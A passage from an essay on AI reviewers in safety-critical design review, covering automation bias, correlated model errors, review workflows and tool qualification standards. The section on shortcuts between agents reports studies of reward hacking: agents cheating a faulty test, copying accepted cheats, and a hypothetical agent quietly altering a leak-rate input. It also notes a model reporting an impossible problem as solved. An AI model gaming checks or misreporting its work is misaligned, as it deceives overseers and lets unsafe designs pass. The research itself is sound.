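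That reassurance depends on the engineer accepting every correct flag. If the AI misses a share *m* of defects and the engineer wrongly dismisses a share *d* of its correct flags, another (1 − *m*)*d* of defects escape. Dismissing one correct flag in ten adds 8.5 percentage points to the 9 percent in the table, nearly doubling it. Clear explanations should help. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), an AI judge found that 99.5 percent of 3,643 reviews that had correctly rejected a faulty program also identified the planted defect. But an explanation helps only if the engineer still reads it after many false alarms.

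*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) treats a person and a computer aid as parts of one system. How well the system works depends on how often each part fails and how differently the two parts fail.

### Why people miss more after the AI reports nothing

Some defects are hard for both engineers and AI reviewers to find. An engineer is therefore more likely to miss defects that the AI missed than defects in general, even if neither sees the other's results.

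An engineer may also check a design less carefully when the AI has flagged nothing. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion presented as coming from an AI when the correction took extra effort. When an AI reviewer misses a defect, correcting the mistake takes a lot of effort because the engineer has to find the defect first.

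A good AI reviewer also makes defects rarer among the items it leaves unflagged. In the earlier example of a review with 2,000 checks, one item in 100 was defective at the start, but only about one in 940 of the unflagged items was. An engineer could read unflagged items for weeks without finding a defect. Taylor's claim that people who seldom see errors come to accept everything would apply most strongly here.

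Time pressure makes this worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people are more likely to miss mistakes when they have to check large amounts of AI-written research quickly. Software teams already have more to check. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite data from more than 10,000 developers showing that the time spent reviewing each proposed change rose 91 percent in teams that used AI heavily.

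### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The most detailed measurements of automation bias when a machine flags nothing come from breast cancer screening. Trained readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be cancer. In a British trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the software's marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference to the share of cancers that the readers recalled.

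The software had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's output, and 19 others later saw them without it.

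| Cancers | Correctly recalled without the software | Correctly recalled with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 46% | 21% |
| All 30 | 68% | 52% |

Readers without the software missed 32 percent of all the cancers but 54 percent of those the software had not marked, so the unmarked cancers were harder for people too. Readers who saw the software's output missed 79 percent of the unmarked cancers. The difficulty of these cancers and the lack of a mark each seem to have raised the miss rate by more than 20 percentage points. Readers with the software also missed 19 percent of the cancers it had marked correctly, so they did not accept every correct flag.

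The two groups contained different people, and Alberdi and colleagues did not assign them at random. Even when the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays, readers recalled only 33 percent of the unmarked cancers with the software, compared with 54 percent without it. The set contained far more cancers, and far more software failures, than ordinary screening does. Nobody had warned the readers that the software would do worse than in the earlier trial, and some didn't notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the software's marks had become more useful because fewer were distracting.

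Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something odd but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Dismissing unmarked features would be a reasonable habit with software that usually marks too much. In earlier tests, the software placed about two marks per case, so a case with no marks was unusual and seemed meaningful. An AI reviewer that raises many false alarms could create the same habit.

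The same group reanalysed the original trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) and found that the software helped some readers and hindered others, which the average had hidden. When using the software, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. The 14.5-point drop needs to be replicated, because it comes from only six readers and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. Still, an organisation should be careful about giving its best engineer an AI's findings before that engineer has read the document.

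Povyakalo's figures also show how much overlap comes from difficulty alone. Without the software, the 44 readers missed 10 percent of the easier cancers and 71 percent of the difficult ones, or about 25 percent of all 60. The software missed 8 of the 45 easier cancers and 11 of the 15 difficult ones, or about 32 percent. If their misses were independent, a reader and the software would both miss about 8 percent of the cancers. Doing the same calculation separately for easier and difficult cancers and then combining the results gives about 14 percent, even if the software doesn't influence the readers. This probably overstates the overlap somewhat, because the researchers sorted the cancers by how many readers had missed them.

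Other studies found a similar pattern. In one reported by Patient Care, doctors identified 37.4 percent of the cancers the software had failed to mark when they worked without it, and 30.1 percent when they used it. Their results on marked cancers hardly changed. *The message matters* reports that people searching for rare cancers missed more of them when the software failed to mark them than when they worked without it.

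According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, US clinics used such software for about 74 percent of mammograms by 2010. The software had outperformed radiologists when tested alone, but large studies of patient records found no significant improvement in diagnosis. The false marks are the likely reason, according to the review. An acceptance test of an AI reviewer alone could be just as misleading about how well the AI and an engineer will perform together.

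### Engineers and other experts who check AI output

Newer AI makes fewer mistakes than that software, but experts can still follow its advice when it is wrong. In a German and Dutch study of mammogram reading, reported by Inside Precision Medicine, wrong AI suggestions could impair the judgement of radiologists at every level of experience.

No published experiment seems to measure how often reactor or structural engineers miss a defect after an AI reviewer has passed it. The closest evidence comes from software engineering. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the places it mentioned.

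Suppose the same thing happens in the review of a containment package. The AI reports eight inconsistent units and a wrong clause number, and the engineer spends the afternoon on those. The total number of findings goes up, but neither of them discusses the page where a valve is missing.

Knowing that an AI produced the work may make people slower without making them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed four files of code with injected faults while a device tracked their eyes. Some sections were labelled as AI-written. The developers spent more time on those sections but did not examine them differently.

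Automation bias may also be weaker in professionals. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy on an object identification task. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of cases, and the cadets in 3.9 percent. But this experiment tested only wrong advice. When an AI reviewer misses a defect and reports nothing, the engineer has no claim to doubt, so the AI's error may mislead engineers more often than these figures suggest.

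*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) raises the stronger objection that many of the studies that found automation bias used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and a reason to hurry. When domain experts did something close to their real job, the effect was much weaker or absent. But the mammogram readers were also experts doing familiar work, though under test conditions, so expertise does not reliably remove the problem. An engineer's second factor probably lies between the ordinary miss rate and the 79 percent for Alberdi's readers. That range is too wide for a safety case, so the organisation will have to measure its own people.

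### Programs that failed together

Replacing the engineer with a second program removes automation bias, but the two programs can still miss the same flaws. Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Reliability calculations for this method assumed that the versions would fail independently.

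*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

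All but four of the programs gave the right answer in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification, which other researchers had already tried out, and did not blame it for the faults. Some parts of the problem were harder, and people made the same mistakes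 there.

The programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got a similar result. They had coding agents from several companies write programs to the same specification in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of a million cases, when about 115 were expected.

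Redundancy still cut failures by about two thirds, from an average of 387 per million cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted. So a second reviewer is still worth having when the reviewers' mistakes overlap, though the expected benefit is smaller than if their mistakes were independent.

When reviewers' mistakes overlap, a pair catches fewer defects than it would if their mistakes were independent, but it is difficult to establish by testing how many fewer. If a pair jointly misses none of the defects in a test, the upper bound on its miss rate is about three divided by the number of defects. Showing that it misses fewer than one defect in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 defects without a joint miss. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, similarly concludes that no practical experiment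 can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

### How often language models share mistakes

Language models have more in common than the students did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this overlap is greater among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. If the same model drafts and reviews a safety analysis, it may therefore approve its own mistakes.

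Adding more models gives diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17. Newer models would probably solve some of those, and the answer key may contain one or two errors. But Chen estimated only about eight joint failures from the overlap between pairs of models, so tests of pairs can understate how often every model on a panel fails on the same problem.

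A majority vote is a poor way to combine design reviewers' judgments. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. If one design reviewer finds that a valve is missing, that finding should stand even if fourteen others missed it.

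*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, recommends approving a change only if several agents all agree. Because a single objection blocks approval, this rule produces more false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 5 percent of sound items, at least one of two reviewers will flag almost 10 percent of them, and at least one of nine will flag about 37 percent. *The End of Code Review* also concedes that an agent may overlook the weaknesses that its own model family tends to write.

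### When a different model, library or method helps

The obvious remedy is a second model from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows what this can achieve. If two reviewers have miss rates *a* and *b*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss a share

*ab* + *ρ* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)) × √(*b*(1 − *b*)).

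Researchers asked 15 models to judge true and false claims, and also read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading these verdicts, pairs from different model families had a correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet both models accepted 8.9 percent of false claims in mixed pairs, only slightly less than the 9.8 percent in same-family pairs. Another method gave a slightly worse result for the mixed pairs.

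Applying the formula to miss rates of 15 and 20 percent shows why. With a correlation of 0.36, the joint miss rate is 8.1 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 6.7 percent, while halving the second reviewer's miss rate instead reduces it to 5.4 percent. A different model is worth adding if it is about as good as the first, but a company should not accept a much weaker one just because it comes from another supplier. Results for individual pairs in Gorbett's test ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a company should test the actual pair before choosing it.

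Two different models that use the same library will share every error in it, such as the outdated concrete rules that let 40 slabs pass. A second reviewer that uses the publisher's own copy of the rules can catch that error, even if it runs on the same model as the first.

Adding a check that uses a different method helps when the reviewers are likely to misread or misunderstand the same thing. An ordinary program can recalculate the peak pressure in the containment from the pipe and coolant data, while the AI reads the written argument. A fluent explanation won't change the program's result, but a wrong assumption about the size of the pipe break will carry over into it unless somebody derives that input separately.

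Even quite different checking methods can miss many of the same errors. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude models 90 proposed changes to a piece of software, all of which had passed the project's own tests. Stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The AI reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but at every setting they accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong changes. This rate measures the second factor in the combined-miss formula, because the project's tests had already missed all 55. The true rate may be lower, as 32 of the changes failed on behaviour that the original request may not have required. More reasoning reduced the misses, with Claude Opus 5.5 accepting 67 percent of the wrong changes at low effort and 45 percent at high effort.

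Checking an AI reviewer for contradictions takes little extra work and doesn't require an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". A model that accepts both must be wrong about at least one. Testers could ask an AI reviewer separately whether a package complies with the leak limit and whether it violates the limit. If it answers yes to both, a person should examine the package. This check won't catch a reviewer that is consistently wrong.

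The second reviewer should also have access to the original documents. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that a model can recognise that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved. A second AI that reads only the first one's report could not tell that this had happened.

### Shortcuts that spread between agents

AI agents that share their work can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. Agents working alone broke the rule only 7 percent of the time.

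Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents who saw in the record a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of agents whose record contained only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it. Marking an earlier acceptance as reversed after an audit lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. When an honest agent gave a warning before an acceptance, 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent when the warning came after. The choice of model also mattered, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

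Suppose an AI agent drafting safety documents can't get a calculated leak rate below the limit, so it quietly changes an input, and the AI reviewer passes the package. If other drafting agents can see the approved package, Vaid's results suggest that some will copy the trick. One miss could then become many identical ones, as with the outdated concrete clause. The reviewer's acceptance test would then underestimate how often it misses defects, because the drafting agents would now be producing more of the kind it misses.

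The AI reviewer in Vaid's test was strict, and Vaid did not check whether it would become more lenient after seeing other reviewers' approvals. The tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Nobody has shown the same spread in engineering documents.

The precautions take so little effort that they are worth taking anyway. Drafting agents should not see the reviewer's past verdicts, and someone should remove a wrongly approved package from the shared files instead of only correcting its label. Work on each new package should also start in a fresh session. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's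 notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it had not.

### Dividing the work between a person and an AI

The order in which people and AI work changes the second factor of the formula. The table compares several arrangements, again using invented figures. Alone, the engineer misses 20 percent of defects and the AI misses 15 percent. If neither sees the other's results, both miss the same 6 percent of defects, so the engineer misses 40 percent of what the AI missed. That share rises to 60 percent when the engineer first sees that the AI reported nothing.

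| Arrangement | Calculation | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Person first, AI second | 20% × 30% | 6% |
| AI first, person reads everything | 15% × 60% | 9% |
| AI first, person reads only the flagged items | 15% × 100% | 15% |
| The same, plus blind re-review of a tenth of the unflagged items | 15% × (90% × 100% + 10% × 40%) | 14.1% |
| Split coverage, half the defects each | (15% + 20%) / 2 | 17.5% |
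| AI first, person reads everything, seeded defects improve attention | 15% × 50% | 7.5% |

Having the person review first and the AI second works best, because the AI's failure to flag a problem can't affect a reading that is already finished. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a small study that also supports this order. Telling reviewers to read first is not enough, however. The readers in Alberdi's study were told to look at the X-rays in the normal way before looking at the software's output, and they still did worse with that output than without it.

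The review software should therefore hide the AI's findings until the engineer has submitted a list. Engineers who later withdraw an item should have to explain why, in case they are withdrawing it only because the AI didn't mention it. Engineers may still be less careful if they know that an AI will check after them. If the engineer's miss rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, and the AI still misses 30 percent of the defects the engineer misses, the pair misses 9 percent and the advantage is gone. The arrangement also saves no reading time.

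Many users will prefer to have the AI review first. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers mostly preferred getting an AI review at the start to requesting one when they wanted it. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

If the AI goes first, it is probably better to show its findings to everyone than to make them optional. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 32 percent of cancers when they had to ask for the AI's marks and 26 percent when the marks always appeared, but false alarms rose from 17 to 30 percent. The order matters less as the AI improves. If the AI misses 2 percent of defects and the engineer accepts all its correct flags, the pair can't miss more than 2 percent.

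**Split coverage.** The AI reviews some material and the engineer reviews the rest, so neither can catch what the other misses. Dividing the pages evenly is the worst option in the table. It works better to assign each reviewer the kinds of defects it is good at finding. If the AI misses 5 percent of mismatched numbers, the engineer misses 12 percent of missing equipment, and the two kinds of defects are equally common, 8.5 percent of them go undetected overall.

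Split coverage is most useful for material that nobody would otherwise read. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers. One remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which the AI had found a possibly fatal error. If no engineer would read an appendix, an AI that misses 15 percent of the defects in it is a large improvement. But if an engineer used to read the appendix in addition to the AI, leaving it to the AI alone makes the review worse.

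In a blind re-review, an engineer reads a random sample of the unflagged items, mixed with some flagged ones, without knowing which are which. Vaid used a version of this to check the program that detected cheating, with AI readers examining every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others in shuffled order.

Engineers will find few defects in the sample. In the review with 2,000 checks, the AI left two defects among 1,883 unflagged items, and a one-tenth sample has only a 19 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample's main use is to measure how much the AI misses in real work, which takes many reviews. Over 50 such reviews, the samples would contain about ten missed defects, and the engineers would find perhaps six of them. If the organisation does not allow for the other four, it will underestimate the AI's miss rate.

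**Seeded defects in live work.** Someone would plant known defects in real documents during ordinary design review. Airports use a similar method to keep security staff alert. Software projects the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it.

To measure the second factor, the organisation should put seeds in items that the AI has already passed, so that the engineer sees each defect without a warning from the AI. The best seeds are the kinds of defect that the AI missed in its acceptance test. If engineers miss 30 of 50 seeds, the estimate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 46 to 72 percent. Seeding also makes defects less rare, which may help engineers stay alert. The improvement from 60 to 50 percent in the table is a guess, so the organisation should compare engineers' results on natural defects before and after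 it starts seeding.

A false leak limit seeded in a containment package stays there after the test ends, unlike a test image of a gun on an airport screen. Seeded errors should therefore exist only in a marked review copy, and someone outside the review team should keep a register of them. Before release, an ordinary program should compare the approved package with the clean original and block it if any seeded error remains.

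## Qualifying the AI reviewer as a tool

An organisation that has measured its AI reviewer's misses still has to persuade an assessor that it may use the tool. Safety engineers have had this problem with ordinary software for decades. They address it with tool qualification, which is documented evidence that an organisation can rely on a software tool for a stated use in safety work.

The standards distinguish tools that can insert a defect from tools that can only fail to reveal one. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a computer, can put an error into a sound program. A program that searches the code for mistakes can only overlook an error that is already there. An AI reviewer that only reports findings belongs to the second group. If it also corrects the documents, it can insert defects, and the standards then require much more evidence.

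### Tool classes in three industries

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and several industries have their own versions of it. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, describes the three classes of support tool in the current 2010 edition. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the safety system's program. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so a fault in it can hide a defect but can't directly create one. The output of a T3 tool, such as a compiler, can become part of the program.

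An AI reviewer fits T2. The company has to justify choosing it, hold documentation that defines its behaviour, and qualify each new version. But the standard's examples of T1 tools, which need no qualification, include requirements and design tools that don't generate code, so a supplier could try to place an AI reviewer of requirements in T1. EL-Sayed considers the T1 classification of such tools a deficiency in the standard, because their errors can still affect safety. He also points out that the demands on T2 and T3 tools don't rise with the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4 and reflects how much risk the system has to remove.

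In aviation, the qualification requirements depend on what work the tool replaces. DO-330, the aviation guidance on tools, applies when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies the tool's output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) states that verifying a checking tool's output includes confirming the activity that the tool took over. When an AI reviewer reports no defects in a document, a company can confirm that only by reviewing the document again. It can therefore avoid qualifying the AI reviewer only if it keeps the full human review.

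Otherwise the tool gets one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs). According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, the TQL depends on the tool's role and on how critical the aircraft software is, with level A software being the most critical.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
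| Could miss an error, and its result justifies cutting other checks too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives. A TQL-5 tool has to meet only 14, and none of those requires evidence about how the supplier built the tool. An AI reviewer that replaces a human reading of the requirements would be TQL-5. If the company also used the reviewer's approval to skip some later tests of level A software, the reviewer would move up to TQL-4.

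LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the aviation rules, under which qualification should give confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the processes the tool replaces. For an AI reviewer, that means comparing its miss rate with that of the human reviewers it replaces. AdaCore says other industries can adopt DO-330 if they define their own criteria and levels, so a nuclear or building regulator could use it too.

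Carmakers follow ISO 26262, whose second edition, from 2018, still applies. ISO confirmed the software part in 2024, according to its *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Under the rules as Siemens summarises them, a company gives each tool two ratings. The tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could not introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. The tool error detection rating is TD1 if confidence is high that the malfunction will be prevented or detected, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases.

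The two ratings together give a tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. For a TI2 tool, TD1 gives TCL1, TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3. Companies must qualify tools at TCL2 and TCL3, but not at TCL1.

The name "tool confidence level" is misleading because even the highest level, TCL1, may not reflect how well the tool works. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that a tool can earn TCL1 because the user's existing processes are very likely to catch its errors. Cadence, which makes chip design software, likewise describes the level as purely a measure of the ability to detect tool errors. An AI reviewer that misses half of all defects could be TCL1 if thorough engineers read everything after it.

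### NVIDIA's reviewer of software requirements

*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes an AI reviewer for the software requirements of DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles. The reviewer checks whether requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down from higher-level ones. It can't change them, and a person decides what to do about each finding.

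The engineers divided the tool into eight processing phases and examined how an error in each could spread. Five of the phases, such as fetching the requirements and storing the results, use ordinary software that behaves the same way every time. Two are mixed, and one consists mainly of analysis by language models. The four main risks the engineers identified were malformed input, malformed output, false alarms and misses. They tuned the tool to minimize misses and accepted more false alarms.

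They rate the tool's impact TI2 because it can mask an error in a safety requirement. They rate error detection TD1, citing safeguards in the tool's design, checks on its input and output, rules for how people use it, and later development work that would expose a missed defect. The expected tool confidence level is TCL1, so the company would not have to qualify the tool. They also say the tool must not be the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate. Its findings can only support an argument based mainly on human review.

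This classification is sensible for an additional reviewer, but it depends on the checks that follow the tool, and people may do those checks less carefully when the tool reports no defects. Di Miscio and Saracino themselves list automation bias and missed defects that lead to complacency as risks.

If, hypothetically, engineers catch 80 percent of the defects the tool misses, and later tests catch three quarters of the rest, 5 percent of the tool's misses reach the vehicle. If the engineers come to trust the tool and catch only 40 percent, that share triples to 15 percent, even though the tool has not changed. ISO 26262 puts no number on "high" or "medium" confidence, so the company has to decide for itself when TD1 stops being justified.

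The reason for building the tool also counts against the rating. Di Miscio and Saracino write that thousands of documents and other work products create tens of millions of pairs to compare, which would take tens of thousands of engineering days by hand. The arithmetic is plausible, since 5,000 items form about 12.5 million pairs. This means that nobody is comparing most of those pairs now. If the tool misses a contradiction between requirement 812 and requirement 4,377, an engineer who reads each requirement separately probably won't notice it either.

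Later tests also have a gap, because engineers derive many software tests from the requirements, so a missing requirement often has no test that could fail. A TD1 rating for error detection may therefore be right for an ambiguous sentence, which every reader sees, but wrong for omissions and for contradictions between distant documents. The company should rate error detection separately for each kind of defect and use the worst applicable rating to set the tool's level.

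The next table shows the result recalculated for weaker checks. Automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest.

| Detection rating | How people might be working | Result | What ISO 26262 then asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD1 | Engineers read every requirement as carefully as they would without the tool | TCL1 | No qualification |
| TD2 | Engineers read everything, but less carefully where the tool reported nothing | TCL2 | Qualification, preferably by validation or development to a safety standard at ASIL D |
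| TD3 | Engineers read only what the tool flagged, and few later checks would reveal a miss | TCL3 | Qualification, with the same preference at ASIL C and D |

At the lower ASILs, ISO 26262's preferred methods are a record of successful use and an assessment of how the supplier developed the tool. Neither suits a language model well. A record of use requires a stable version and a way to notice failures, but the defects a reviewer misses usually go unnoticed. Suppliers keep most of their training process confidential, and the developers of the leading models don't appear to build them to a functional safety standard. That leaves validation, which for an AI reviewer means an acceptance test on known defects. Under ISO 26262, validation should also examine how the tool reacts to abnormal conditions, such as a corrupted file or a missing document.

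NVIDIA would do well to run such a test even at TCL1. NVIDIA also plans to use reviewers like this one to catch errors in requirements written by AI. It would then have to justify TD1 again, because no human author would have thought through each requirement.

### Varying answers and missing specifications

Tool qualification assumes that a tool that passes a test today will pass it again tomorrow. A language model may not, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Users can often remove most of this randomness. The structural design system that checks designs against Chinese codes ran its model at the least random setting, and repeated one-shot designs received identical scores.

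A model that always gives the same answer to the same input is easier to test, but it may still answer differently if an engineer writes "shall not exceed" instead of "must stay below". An acceptance test should therefore describe the same defect in several wordings.

The lack of a full specification is harder to deal with. A conventional checking program has a list of rules that a tester can try one by one, but nobody can write such a list for a language model. The organisation can instead specify the job, for instance that the reviewer must list every value in a containment section that differs from the current licence. The qualification then covers only that job, even if the model seems equally good at others.

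TQL-5 is probably the best fit among the existing schemes because it involves testing the tool as a black box against its stated use. However, its 14 objectives depend on the user being able to keep the tool unchanged, and the suppliers of hosted models decide how long that is possible.

### New standards and proposals

The third edition of IEC 61508 would tighten the rules for support tools. Voting on the software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association expects the edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The edition's new Annex H would be mandatory for anyone who claims to follow the standard.

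EL-Sayed's slides describe the scheme in a 2024 draft. A tool that can fail to detect errors is in impact class 2. Error detection is rated TD1 if someone can catch the error in the tool's input or output, TD2 if the error shows up only in data derived from them, and TD3 if neither check takes place. The draft then sets a minimum level of confidence in the tool's use, from TUS-1 to TUS-4.

| Safety level | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
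|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-1 |
| 3 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-2 |
| 4 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |

These definitions would make NVIDIA's argument harder to defend. An engineer who rereads the requirements is checking the tool's input, which counts as TD1. A software test that fails months later checks derived data, so it counts only as TD2. A company that relied on later tests at level 3 would need TUS-2. For TUS-2, the draft strongly recommends assessing the tool in its working context, controlling its configuration, recording its use and having a process for handling its faults. For TUS-3, it also strongly recommends evidence of how the supplier specified and verified the tool, which a company using a commercial language model would struggle to get.

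The new edition says little about AI as a reviewer. The draft scope that BSI published concerns the algorithms in the safety system itself, and for some AI algorithms it refers readers to ISO/IEC TS 22440, which may matter more here. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of TS 22440 contains requirements for AI used "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", which should include AI reviewers. TS 22440 is unfinished, and the comment period on a draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until TS 22440 is published, organisations have ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024 that offers only guidance on using AI to develop safety functions.

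The car industry will wait longer. Omnex (2026), a consultancy, reports that the third edition of ISO 26262 was due for a second draft in late 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. It lists AI validation among the gaps the committees should address. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in 2024, and ISO (2026) lists a February proposal for a new multi-part version. An organisation classifying an AI reviewer in 2026 therefore has to use rules written with other software in mind.

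Otten and colleagues propose rating uses of language models by the impact of a wrong output and by autonomy, on four levels from assisted to fully automated. They give design review assistants as an example of low-risk use, for which they recommend continuous monitoring. Highly autonomous uses whose output directly affects verification results are high risk and need comprehensive validation and a fallback. A review assistant moves towards the high-risk group if engineers stop reading the pages it doesn't flag.

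*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes rules for a language model that analyses hazards. The model must grade its confidence in each hazard, give its evidence, flag every standard it cites for a person to check, and never present its work as ready for certification. These rules make an analysis easier to review. But the confidence grades come from the model whose reliability is in doubt, and any hazard it misses gets no grade.

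### Checking the evidence instead of the reviewer

An organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by having the AI produce something that a small, conventional program can check, such as an executable rule, a calculation or a formal proof. The organisation then qualifies the program and doesn't have to trust the AI's judgement. Aviation guidance already addresses how to use a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one.

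The clearest example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, so reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months.

Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An AI can write the steps by any method, but a small program called the kernel has to accept each one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that a separately written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

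The next day, Lean's users certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four criteria, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles.
- The theorem it proves is that statement and not a similar one.
- Independent checkers accept the proof.

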